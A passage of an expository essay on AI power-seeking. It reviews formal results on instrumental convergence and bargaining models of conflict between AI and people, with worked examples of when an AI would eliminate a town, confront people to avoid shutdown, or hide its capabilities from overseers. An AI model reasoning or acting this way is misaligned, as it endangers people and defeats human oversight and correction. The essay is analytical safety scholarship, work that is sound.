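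In a single choice between any two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With n options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 1/4 for three options. These chances aren't very reassuring if one of the options is a takeover. Tarsney notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

Gallow does find three biases. One is towards options that leave less to chance, if the random numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The value of an option with only one possible result is a single random number, which may be very high or low. The value of an option that could lead to many worlds is an average of many such numbers, which is seldom extreme. The more predictable option is therefore more often the best one, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three options,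 the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them and be certain to get *a*. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each result is equally likely to be the one the agent now wants most, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

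Finally, the agent is biased towards having more choices later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. Suppose a game offers a different prize on each of five days and ends when the agent takes one. The agent takes the first day's prize only if it is the best of the five, so it waits with probability 4/5.

None of these biases clearly favours killing people. An attack might leave a great deal to chance, because its result could depend heavily on how people responded. A world without people might offer the AI fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing it to make decisions. People might try to change the AI's desires, but they might also help satisfy them.

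Gallow shows that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. In one example, the choice is between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which any survivor gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent that settles on a whole plan in advance will probably play roulette, because far more of the available plans begin with it.

Much of this weakness comes from treating the worlds as unrelated. An agent that likes one world because it is full of paperclips will probably like other worlds full of paperclips, and metal will help it reach all of them. Bostrom and Omohundro had goals with this kind of pattern in mind, and purely random desires hardly ever have one. Gallow's result is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can predict disaster while knowing nothing about an AI's desires, but it is much less informative about an AI that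 is known to want as much as possible of something.

### An unfamiliar model of the world

An agent seeks power by doing what it believes will give it power. Wang (2025), in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, points out that most predictions assume an AI's world model, its internal picture of how the world works, will resemble ours. If it doesn't, the AI may not seek any of the familiar kinds of power. An AI without the idea of ownership, for example, would see no reason to acquire money. But an AI with a different world model might also discover kinds of power nobody has thought of, which people would be slow to recognise or guard against.

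An unfamiliar world model might not make the AI any safer for others. If it didn't represent the people of the mining town as agents, it wouldn't fear them or want to rule them, but it wouldn't think of trading with them either. It might flood their valley without recognizing that anyone lived there. Wang therefore wants researchers to work on aligning AI systems' world models as well as their values.

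The argument is stronger for money and political office than for energy, which any machine needs to run. It is also weaker for AI systems trained on human writing, since they can learn how people think about power.

### When power ranks an agent's options

Tarsney defends a narrower version of the claim that agents converge on power. An agent in his framework chooses among lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every final outcome. It has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Its goals come from a distribution that favours no outcome and excludes only indifference between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

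He proves what such an agent would do when choosing between two positions, X and Y, in four cases:

| How X compares with Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | It is more likely to choose X |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | It is practically certain to choose X |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and at least one more | It is at least as likely to choose X |
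| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | It is more likely to choose X |

"Room to improve in every direction" means that, from any lottery in Y, the agent could shift a little probability from any possible outcome to any other. An all-purpose resource such as money or energy may come close to allowing this. An agent would then accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the better position.

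Survival usually fits the table too, because death leaves an agent with only one lottery, and the agent could get roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices don't fit, since they make some things possible and rule out others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict a random agent's choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, with the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each.

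| Agent | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses A because it mainly wants protection from disaster, while the agent that is hard to please chooses B for a better chance of the one thing it likes. Which position has more power therefore depends on the kind of goal the agent has.

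The prediction doesn't depend on the agent's goals if one of the positions is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Someone with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no other position is better, whatever the agent wants. Because the value of a position changes gradually with the lotteries it offers, near-absolute power is almost as attractive. We can therefore predict more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about one choosing between two promotions.

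Even then, the agent has to compare the attempt with leaving things as they are. If absolute power is worth 1 to it, a failed attempt 0 and not trying 0.5, it will try to seize power when its chance of success is above 50%. If not trying is worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the convergence in a world like ours, where no one can hope for absolute power and pursuing power may rule out a quiet private life.

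### What the others would lose

In Tarsney's sense, an agent can have power without taking it from anyone else. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. But if two of them want different toppings and neither will give way, at most one can be sure of getting what they want.

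People would not defer to an AI about everything, so an AI could have near-absolute power only if people had lost most of their ability to stop it. This is the theorems' clearest implication for other agents, and it concerns their freedom, not their survival. An agent in complete control of the mining town could let the people live much as before, put them to work or kill them.

An agent in secure control that prefers to keep its options open has a reason not to kill other agents, because, as Turchin pointed out, it couldn't bring them back. Thorstad mentions Gallow's related point that disempowering people might rule out some options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

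An agent's interest in keeping its options open protects people only while it is undecided about its goals. Once it knows it wants to flood a valley, for example, the option of keeping a living town there has no value to it. And if its control isn't secure, killing people might preserve more options than it destroys.

### One mine, several goals

Suppose an agent is certain to win a fight with the mining town. If it trades, it gets 50 tonnes of copper a year. If it eliminates the townspeople and runs the mine with its own machines, it gets nothing in the first year, because of the fighting and the repairs, and 100 tonnes in every year after that. Its choice depends on what it wants:

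| What the agent wants | Result of trade | Result of elimination | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much copper as possible in one year | 50 tonnes | 0 tonnes | Trade |
| As much copper as possible in ten years | 500 tonnes | 900 tonnes | Elimination |
| 40 tonnes as soon as possible | Done in the first year | Done in the second year | Trade |
| As much as possible in ten years, counting the deaths as a loss of 500 tonnes | 500 | 400 | Trade |
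| As much as possible in ten years without killing anyone | 500 tonnes | Against its rule | Trade |
| The obedience of the townspeople | Little obedience | Nobody left to obey | Neither: it would subordinate them |

The agent that wants 40 tonnes leaves the town alone because eliminating it would take longer. Gallow gives a similar example of an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, where taking over the world would delay the delivery.

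But a limit on the amount isn't enough to protect the town. Like the AI that goes on guarding its red car, the agent might want to protect its 40 tonnes from the townspeople, who could steal them. An agent that settles for a good-enough result can still be drawn to power, too. Suppose an agent at the robot's fork picks at random among the final positions it finds acceptable. If we know nothing about which positions those are, it has a two-in-three chance of ending up at one of the benches.

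Turner tried to limit an agent's effects more directly with attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for doing its task and penalises it for changing how well it could do a range of other tasks. Seizing a mine would greatly change what the agent could do, so the agent would receive a large penalty. In small grid worlds, the method made agents cautious even when the other tasks were random. Turner also got it to work in more complex environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. However, the penalty covers harm to other people only if the harm changes what the agent could do.

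A short horizon protects the town from an attack whose benefits take a long time to arrive. In the example, elimination and trade have each yielded 100 tonnes after two years, and elimination is better from then on. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) gives three conditions for dangerous power-seeking: long-term motivation, an ability to plan strategically, and incentives that make seeking power the best choice. He expects planning and long-term motivation to emerge by default.

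An agent with a short horizon may still steal from the town if it can do so quickly. If an unguarded warehouse holds 60 tonnes of copper, the agent with one year will steal them instead of buying 50, because it won't care that the town never trades with it again.

Goals about an agent's own conduct can protect others no matter how much the agent would gain by harming them. An agent that refuses to kill leaves the townspeople alive whether the mine holds 900 tonnes or nine million. But an agent that wants as few killings as possible has a goal about an outcome, and that goal could give it reason to disarm the town, watch everyone in it and rule them permanently.

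Tarsney grants that if agents can have preferences about their own conduct, we can't be certain they will choose even a position that is better in every direction. But if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to dislike it, so agents might still lean towards power on balance.

Such a rule also protects other agents only from the acts it forbids. An agent that won't kill might still buy up all the food, or build a second agent that has no such rule. A rule against taking things that their owners haven't freely given would cover more, but the agent could still deceive the owners into giving them.

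An agent's slight concern for humanity may not protect people if it doesn't grow with the stakes. Over ten years, eliminating the townspeople gains the agent 400 tonnes, so counting their deaths as a loss of 500 tonnes is enough to save them. Over a hundred years, eliminating them gains it 4,900 tonnes, and the same concern is far too small.

What the agent cares about also matters. Russell's AI wants to rid people of cancer, yet it gives them tumours. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work on "empowerment", a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what they later observe. In a game between an agent and a human, an agent that minimised the human's empowerment became an adversary, while maximising human empowerment made agents helpful. An agent that wants people to keep their power has a reason to leave decisions to them that an agent concerned only with their health lacks. An agent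 trying to empower a whole town would still have to decide whose power to increase, because the miners can't all have the final say over the same mine.

An agent that wants people to obey it has a reason to keep them alive, but it wouldn't want to leave them free. If it only wants somebody to obey it, it can build obedient machines, and the townspeople are then worth no more to it than to any other agent. If it wants these particular people to obey, it can't replace them, and it will go on ruling them after the copper has run out. An agent that wants them to suffer is worse still. Surrendering the mine might save them from an agent that wants copper, but surrendering to this one would only help it hurt them.

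If an agent's goals were drawn at random in a way that treated all outcomes alike, it would be exactly as likely to want people to suffer as to want them to flourish. But AI systems learn a great deal from human behaviour, which includes cruelty and domination as well as kindness, and designers try to encourage the kindness. Theorems about random goals cannot be used to estimate how well designers will succeed.

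## How much depends on relative strength, scarcity and rivals

The agent that wanted the town's copper was certain to win, but few agents can count on that. An agent with dangerous goals may hold back if it might lose. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that an AI's choice depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with what it would get if it attacked and won or attacked and lost. He concludes that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly overpower humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. Such an AI has less reason to attack and is less likely to succeed if it does.

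### When an attack is worth the risk

Let W be the value of victory to the agent, L the value of defeat, K the value of cooperating, and p the agent's chance of winning. It attacks if

pW + (1 − p)L > K, which means p > (K − L)/(W − L).

Suppose victory is worth 100 to an agent, defeat 0 and cooperation 20. The agent then attacks if its chance of winning is above 20%. With a 10% chance, it expects 10 from attacking and 20 from cooperating, so it cooperates, even though it would take everything if it could. With a 90% chance, it expects 90 from attacking, so it attacks. Two agents with the same goals can therefore treat other agents differently because one is stronger.

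This assumes that the agent values resources in proportion to their amount. Many agents would get less out of each extra unit. If value is the square root of resources, 100 units are worth 10 and 20 units are worth about 4.5, so the agent needs a chance of about 45% before it attacks. It is risk-averse, meaning that it prefers a smaller sure gain to a gamble with a higher average. The smallest sure share it would accept instead of attacking is 100p² units, compared with 100p for an agent that is neutral about risk:

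| Chance of winning | Share that satisfies a risk-neutral agent | Share that satisfies a square-root agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 95% | 95 | About 90 |

Risk aversion matters most when the two sides are evenly matched. An agent that is almost sure to win demands almost everything, however cautious it is.

Some goals make an agent reckless instead. If an AI needs 60 units to complete its only project and has no use for less, it would gamble a share of 20 on even a tiny chance of victory. If it needs only 20 units, cooperation already gives it all it wants. Shulman suggests that if people can't build AI systems that are robustly safe, they might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. He also suggests that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it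 would get by winning. For example, raising the share from 20 to 40 units raises the required chance of victory from 20% to 40% for the risk-neutral agent, and from 45% to 63% for the square-root agent. But the AI has to believe the promise, and in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects commitment problems to be especially likely between AI and people.

### Attacking to avoid being switched off

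Cooperation can be risky for the agent too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns a reward r in every period it operates. In each period, people shut it down for good with probability h. The AI can confront them once, at a loss of C, and after that nobody can shut it down. With discount factor δ, cooperating is worth r/(1 − δ(1 − h)) and confronting is worth δr/(1 − δ) − C.

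With r = 1, δ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, cooperating is worth about 50 to the AI and confronting people is worth 99 − C, so it confronts them unless it would lose more than about 49 periods' worth of reward by doing so. With the same h, an AI with δ = 0.9 never confronts people, because cooperating is worth about 9.2 to it and confronting at most 9. If people become quicker to shut down the AI with δ = 0.99, so that h = 0.1, cooperating is worth only about 9.2 to it, and it would give up nearly 90 periods' worth of reward to remove the threat.

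Saklakov concludes that peace is not stable if the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, because either they would see the danger and shut it down first, or it would act before they could.

However, Saklakov assumes that a confrontation always succeeds, which leaves out the uncertainty that Shulman thought important. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt means immediate shutdown. Confronting is then worth 99p − C. If C is zero, the patient AI needs about a 51% chance of success for confrontation to be worthwhile, and if C is 20 it needs about 71%. With h = 0.1 and C = 0, a 10% chance is enough. So within this model, people are safest if they could easily defeat the AI but seldom shut it down.

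The model also assumes that nothing changes over time, so it implies that an AI with reason to confront people should do so at once. But an AI that is growing stronger might do better to wait. If its chance of winning is 30% this year and will be 90% in a few years, it has a good reason to cooperate for now, but that reason will weaken as its chances improve.

### Whether one agent's power is another's loss

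People would lose power if an AI defeated them, but an AI might become powerful without fighting anyone. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich and be able to do much more, and the patients may be able to do more too. But you are less powerful if someone has illegitimate power over you, which Bales calls domination.

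Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to, the ability to achieve goals. Power over others comes at their expense, but power-to need not, so AI systems gaining power does not by itself show that people will lose it. People might lose power if an AI used its new abilities to control them, take resources they need, or change the world in ways that make it harder to live in.

Bales describes two other losses. People are incapacitated if they can no longer build good lives from day to day, and disenfranchised if they no longer influence the direction of civilisation. If people kept the Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, for example, people would be largely disenfranchised but could still live well.

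An AI has reason to rule people only if it is strong enough to control them but still benefits from their labour or is at risk from their resistance. Bales calls this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. An AI that grows steadily stronger might pass through the zone and then leave people alone, especially if its goals are modest. Or any AI able to control people may already be too capable to have a use for them, in which case the zone doesn't exist. Even inside the zone, an AI has reason to rule only if force works better than trade, and people would resist with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

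But an AI can take people's land without ruling them. Beyond the Goldilocks zone, the danger comes from AI systems whose goals cover vast distances and long periods, because such goals can use almost any amount of resources. On Bales's analysis, then, subordination is a danger mainly at middling strength, but the danger that an AI will take what people need remains as it gets stronger. Bales thinks the arguments for expecting AI systems with such far-reaching goals are speculative, and guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

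### Power in a maze

How often one agent's gain is another's loss also depends on the environment. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, calculated this for a maze with 31 cells. They extended Turner's measure of power, an agent's average success across many goals, to two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI. The human agent learned the best way to pursue each of many random goals before the AI had learned anything. Harris and Suo then froze the human agent's behaviour and let the AI learn its best response for random goals unrelated to the human's.

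They calculated each agent's power for every combination of positions and measured the correlation between the two agents' power. A correlation of 1 would mean that the combinations that gave one agent more power always gave the other more too, and a negative correlation means that they tended to give the other less.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (δ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
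| Far-sighted agents (δ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

So the agents' interests conflicted in all four versions, although their goals were unrelated. When short-sighted agents could block each other, both had less power in neighbouring cells, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI instead gained power from positions where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor above 0.9. In their earlier experiment on a grid of nine cells, the conflict over power persisted until the correlation between the two agents' goals reached about 0.2.

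The agents could get in each other's way even when they were able to share a cell, because each agent's random goals were about both agents' positions. The human might want itself in a corner and the AI in the centre, while the AI wanted to be somewhere else. A human that cared only about its own position would have lost nothing when cells could be shared. The human also couldn't adapt once the AI started learning, and the two couldn't trade. The experiment is good evidence that unrelated goals don't guarantee peaceful coexistence, but we can't infer much from its numbers about how often such agents would fight.

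*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a third agent in a newer set of gridworlds. An assistant learns to help one user while a bystander pursues a goal nearby. The researchers then measure how much the bystander can still do. The assistant's training objective didn't include this measure, so any power the bystander loses is a side effect, much like the harm an indifferent agent does when it digs up the ground under a town.

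### Scarcity and the ability to fight

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), the DeepMind researchers Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied two agents that learned by trial and error to collect apples in a game called Gathering. The apples grew back after a while. Each agent could also fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a set time after two hits. Hitting the other agent earned no reward in itself, so the only reason to do it was to have the apples to oneself.

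Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long an agent stayed away after being hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or absences were long. The second result fits Shulman's condition, because a longer absence makes victory more valuable. More patient agents also fired more, presumably because the benefit of removing a rival arrives later. But when apples were very abundant, even patient agents left each other alone, since the apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them.

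In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunted prey, and both earned a reward if they were close together when one of them caught it. The wolves hunted together more often when the reward for a joint catch was larger, or when they could share it from farther apart.

The researchers also compared agents with smaller and larger neural networks, a rough stand-in for mental capacity. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks being better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples in Gathering, and coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone in Wolfpack.

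This is evidence against Hall's view that intelligence in itself makes agents kinder, and equally against the view that it makes them more ruthless. But the agents were tiny networks that couldn't talk or make promises. An agent that was hit always came back, so Gathering models driving a competitor away temporarily rather than killing it.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that shared a resource with room for between one and six of them, like cars at a charging station. Each round, an agent either tried to use it or held back. If there was room for everyone who tried, they each won a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, those who had held back won instead. Small language models forecast demand from the numbers in recent rounds, and in the more sophisticated groups the agents used different models and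 adapted to their results.

The sophisticated groups overloaded the resource less often than simple agents when there was room for more than about half of the agents, and more often when there was less room. When there was room for only one agent, a group that could also form factions overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, while its most successful type of agent won 84.2% of its rounds. These agents probably won mostly by holding back, which counts as a win under the rules when the resource is overloaded.

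The comparison also favours the simple agents, because Johnson set them to try at exactly the right average rate, such as one round in seven when there was room for one, while the others did not know the capacity. The agents could not attack each other in this game either, so it shows that scarcity can make competition wasteful even without deliberate harm.

Experiments with larger language models also had mixed results. Agents in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) turned to a forbidden power source once their shared battery was empty, but halving the number of jobs in *The Energy Society* (2026) didn't make every agent worse off.

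### Leaving instead of fighting

If scarcity causes conflict, an agent that can reach more resources elsewhere may have less reason to fight. Alexey Potapov develops this idea in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy*, starting from Saklakov's model. An AI that built factories in space would at first have to import precision parts and tools from Earth, and would gradually learn to make them itself. Mars, for example, could supply carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many useful minerals. Potapov thinks such a project could be feasible over decades to a century.

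As the AI came to depend less on Earth, people would have fewer ways to shut it down, so h would fall. An early attack would also cut the AI off from parts it still needed, so C would be high at the start. Both changes favour cooperation. Potapov's argument is qualitative, but Saklakov's formula gives some idea of how much depends on speed. With r = 1 and δ = 0.99, suppose the risk of shutdown is 1% per period until the AI is independent and zero afterwards:

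| When the AI becomes independent | Value of cooperating | Confronting people pays if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 49 |
| After 50 periods | 68 | 31 |
| After 10 periods | 91 | 8 |

An AI that can leave soon has little to gain by fighting its way out. But its preparations might alarm people and make them quicker to shut it down, which would raise h again. Potapov accepts that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and the AI may be unable to show that it won't turn on them later.

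Once the AI is independent, it no longer needs people's cooperation, and attacking them would disrupt its work much less. Potapov answers that its main reasons for attacking would also have weakened, because it wouldn't need the Earth's resources and would have little to fear from people.

This answer deals with fear better than with resources, although people on Earth might still build a rival AI. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares pointed out, an agent that takes the asteroids can take the Earth as well. Suppose the agent that wants copper finds a distant deposit where each of its machines would extract 10 tonnes a year, compared with 8 in the mining town after allowing for the townspeople's resistance. While it has few machines, the agent sends them all to the distant deposit. But if the machines can build more machines, it will eventually have enough for both places, and each one it sends to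 the town will still add 8 tonnes a year. Agents in Gathering stayed peaceful when apples were abundant because each could pick only so many, but an AI that can copy itself doesn't have that limit.

Resources in space can remove the conflict with an agent that wants a fixed amount, but they only postpone it with an agent that always wants more. People could lengthen the delay by making the Earth harder to take.

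People might also be able to deter an attack. Bales imagines that they have very destructive weapons and could still use them after being attacked. Even a purely selfish AI might then leave them the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. Abundance makes deterrence easier, because the AI would gain relatively little by taking the Earth. Suppose taking it would add a billionth to what the AI already has, but carry a one-in-a-million chance of losing a hundredth of its possessions. The expected loss would be ten times the gain. But deterrence would work this way only if people could do that much damage. An AI spread over thousands of solar systems might have nothing important within their reach, and while it was still nearby, it would have a strong reason to disable the weapons if it could do so safely.

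### One dominant agent or several

If one agent has a decisive strategic advantage, how it treats the others depends almost entirely on its goals. If several agents have similar strength, each must also consider what the others would do if it attacked. Neither Saklakov nor Bales models this formally, but a small example shows how rivals could protect a weaker party.

Suppose one AI has a strength of 6, a rival AI has 3 and people have 1, and each side's chance of winning a war is its share of the combined strength of everyone fighting. If people fight alone, the strongest AI has about an 86% chance of defeating them. If the rival helps them, the chance falls to 60%. If cooperation is worth 70% as much to the strongest AI as victory, and defeat is worth nothing, it attacks only if it expects the rival to stay out.

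The rival AI has a selfish reason to help people. If the strongest AI absorbed people's strength, it would become more dangerous to the rival. And in a war between the two AIs, an alliance with people would raise the rival's chance of winning from 33% to 40%. States have often allied against their strongest neighbour for similar reasons.

But suppose both AIs become a hundred times stronger while people stay the same. People's help then raises the rival's chance only from about 33.3% to 33.4%, so it is worth little to the rival. People's value as allies may therefore decline as AI systems improve, just as their value as workers may.

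The AIs could also divide what people have, so that neither falls behind the other. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland this way in the late eighteenth century. Bales mentions that a coalition of AI systems might sign a binding agreement to seize control and use it for the goals of every member. If seizing control this way were easy enough, it could appeal even to systems with modest goals. Much depends on whether AI systems can make agreements with one another more easily than with people, and whether people have anything to offer such a coalition.

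Alliances might also be more complicated than two opposing sides. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a simulation in which agents share some of their genes and are rewarded for helping relatives. It predicts, but does not show, that scarcity could limit cooperation to close relatives. One group might then be allied with two others that attack each other. If AI systems formed alliances this way, people allied with one AI could still be at risk from its enemies.

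Trade with several advanced AIs may protect people less than trade with one, by analogy with trade between countries. Bales cites research by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, who found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make war more likely, because a country then depends less on peace with any one of them. In Thompson's model of competing superintelligences, however, people get better terms if they can move to another ruler. The two results are compatible, because competition can improve the terms people get while making each AI more willing to do without them.

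Weaker parties can also suffer in conflicts between others. Two AIs at war might destroy power stations and farmland to weaken each other, without caring whether the people who depended on them survived. Even without a war, AIs racing for resources might not slow down for people's sake, as Greenblatt warned, while a dominant AI could do so without losing much. A very large number of AI systems, each with only modest needs, could also take everything between them, which Bales compares to locusts stripping a field.

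With several AIs, people depend less on the goals of any one. If each AI had a 20% chance of caring about people, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five cared would be about 67%. That AI would also have to be strong enough to protect people, or able to persuade the others to accept safeguards. Having more AIs would also raise the chance that at least one was actively hostile. The chances may not be independent, since AIs trained by similar methods could easily share the same faults, and five AIs with the same faults would be little safer than one.

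## Whether unequal agents can reach and keep a bargain

A war destroys some of what the two sides want, so both could do better by agreeing beforehand on a division that reflects their chances of winning, even if one is much stronger. The political scientist James Fearon therefore argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that an explanation of why two rational sides fight has to show why they didn't find a settlement both preferred, not just that one of them expected to gain.

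Suppose an AI and people have to divide a prize worth 100. If they fight, the AI has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. The AI expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, and people expect 30 − 10 = 20. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the AI between 60 and 80 to fighting, and the set of such divisions is called the bargaining range. More generally, if the AI's chance of victory is p, and in a war the AI loses the equivalent of a share a of the prize and people lose a share b, the AI's share in the bargaining range runs from p − a to p + b.

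As Shulman suggested, people can make an attack less attractive by offering the AI more. If the AI had a 95% chance of victory, it would want at least 85, and both sides would still gain by avoiding a war. A stronger AI therefore gets a better deal but still has no reason to fight. This assumes that the two sides can divide the prize finely enough, and that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share worth the same on average.

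### Why a bargain can fail

Fearon gives three explanations of how rational sides could still end up fighting: private information, indivisible goods and commitment problems.

Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and this private information can prevent a bargain. If the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of victory and people think it has only 50%, the AI will want at least 80 and people at least 40, which adds up to more than the prize. Talking may not settle the question, because each side has reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason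 to believe its claims, and revealing its plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

Two sides may fail to reach a bargain because the prize is hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation for war, since the sides can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

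In a commitment problem, both sides can see a deal that is better than fighting, but at least one of them would gain by breaking it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Neither can trust the other to keep a truce. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate, but in the tournaments that Hall relied on, a player who was cheated could retaliate in the next round.

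The gunslingers' problem gets worse as the advantage of attacking first grows. Suppose the AI's chance of victory is 80% if it attacks first and 55% if people do. The AI can then expect 70 from attacking first, and people can expect 35 from doing the same, so no division of 100 will satisfy both.

### When one side is growing stronger

A deal can also fail because one side will be stronger later. Suppose the prize is worth 100 in every period, both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, and the winner of a war keeps the prize for good. The whole stream is then worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. The AI's chance of victory is 70% now and will be 95% from the next period on. If people fight now, they can expect

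0.3 × 1,000 − 10 = 290.

If they wait, a war will be worth only 0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40 to them. The AI will then have no reason to leave them more than that, which comes to 4 in each period. The most it can give them in the meantime is the whole of this period's prize, so peace is worth at most

100 + 0.9 × 40 = 136.

People therefore do better by striking first, although they will probably lose.

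Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 30 in every period, since people would have 300 instead of 290 and the AI would have 700 instead of 690. But both can see in advance that, from the next period on, the AI could get 960 by leaving people 4 per period, compared with 700 if it kept the deal. The deal can fail even if the AI is honest about its present intentions and people don't expect it to attack because, as Fearon points out, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept.

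Fearon notes that the declining side would not need to strike now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. That commitment wouldn't be enough here, because by the next period a war will be worth 940 to the AI, which would then rather fight than leave people more than 6 per period.

The AI could do more by limiting its own growth. If its chance of victory rose only to 77%, a later war would be worth 220 to people, and peace could be worth as much as 100 + 0.9 × 220 = 298 to them, so they would have no reason to attack. The AI would benefit too, because it could keep as much as 710, compared with 690 from a war now. European states sometimes did something similar by letting their rivals make gains when they gained territory themselves.

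### War between AI and people

Goldstein thinks these problems would be worse between AI and people than they usually are between states. The two sides would find it hard to agree on who would win, because they have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Biological weapons might do nothing to machines. The two sides might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some people may be unable to imagine an AI as anything but an obedient tool, so they wouldn't think of bargaining with it.

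An AI also has a reason to hide its strength. In the example above, people would attack if they knew its chance of victory was about to rise. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a similar situation, in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs aren't too common and can hide their abilities easily enough, all of them do, including the well-meaning ones. Concealment is then no evidence of bad goals, and people can't learn from tests how capable an AI is. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone.

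Goldstein gives several reasons to expect the balance of power to shift quickly. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may help design their successors. He cites a later argument by Fearon that rational sides can often bargain through a gradual shift in power, so sudden jumps may be the most dangerous.

Some of the concessions that people and an AI are likely to bargain over would change the balance of power between them. If they disagree about an off-switch or the AI's freedom to improve itself, whichever side gets its way will also be stronger in the next dispute. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland. The Finns were reluctant to give them up partly because they thought he would use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would rather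 have avoided.

A war between AI and people might also be hard to limit. States at war often stop at a river or a border, or spare each other's civilians, because each expects the other to respect the same limit. An AI might have no civilians or cities for people to spare, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. He also proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions.

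Limiting growth addresses the commitment problem most directly, but someone has to enforce the limit. Goldstein focuses on AI about as powerful as humans. He thinks bargaining models apply little to a vastly stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. If the AI were certain to win and would lose only a thousandth of the prize by fighting, it would accept no less than 99.9% of the prize in a bargain.

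### Rights to property and contract

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people could make peace more attractive by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company has reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the conflict with these payoffs:

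| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
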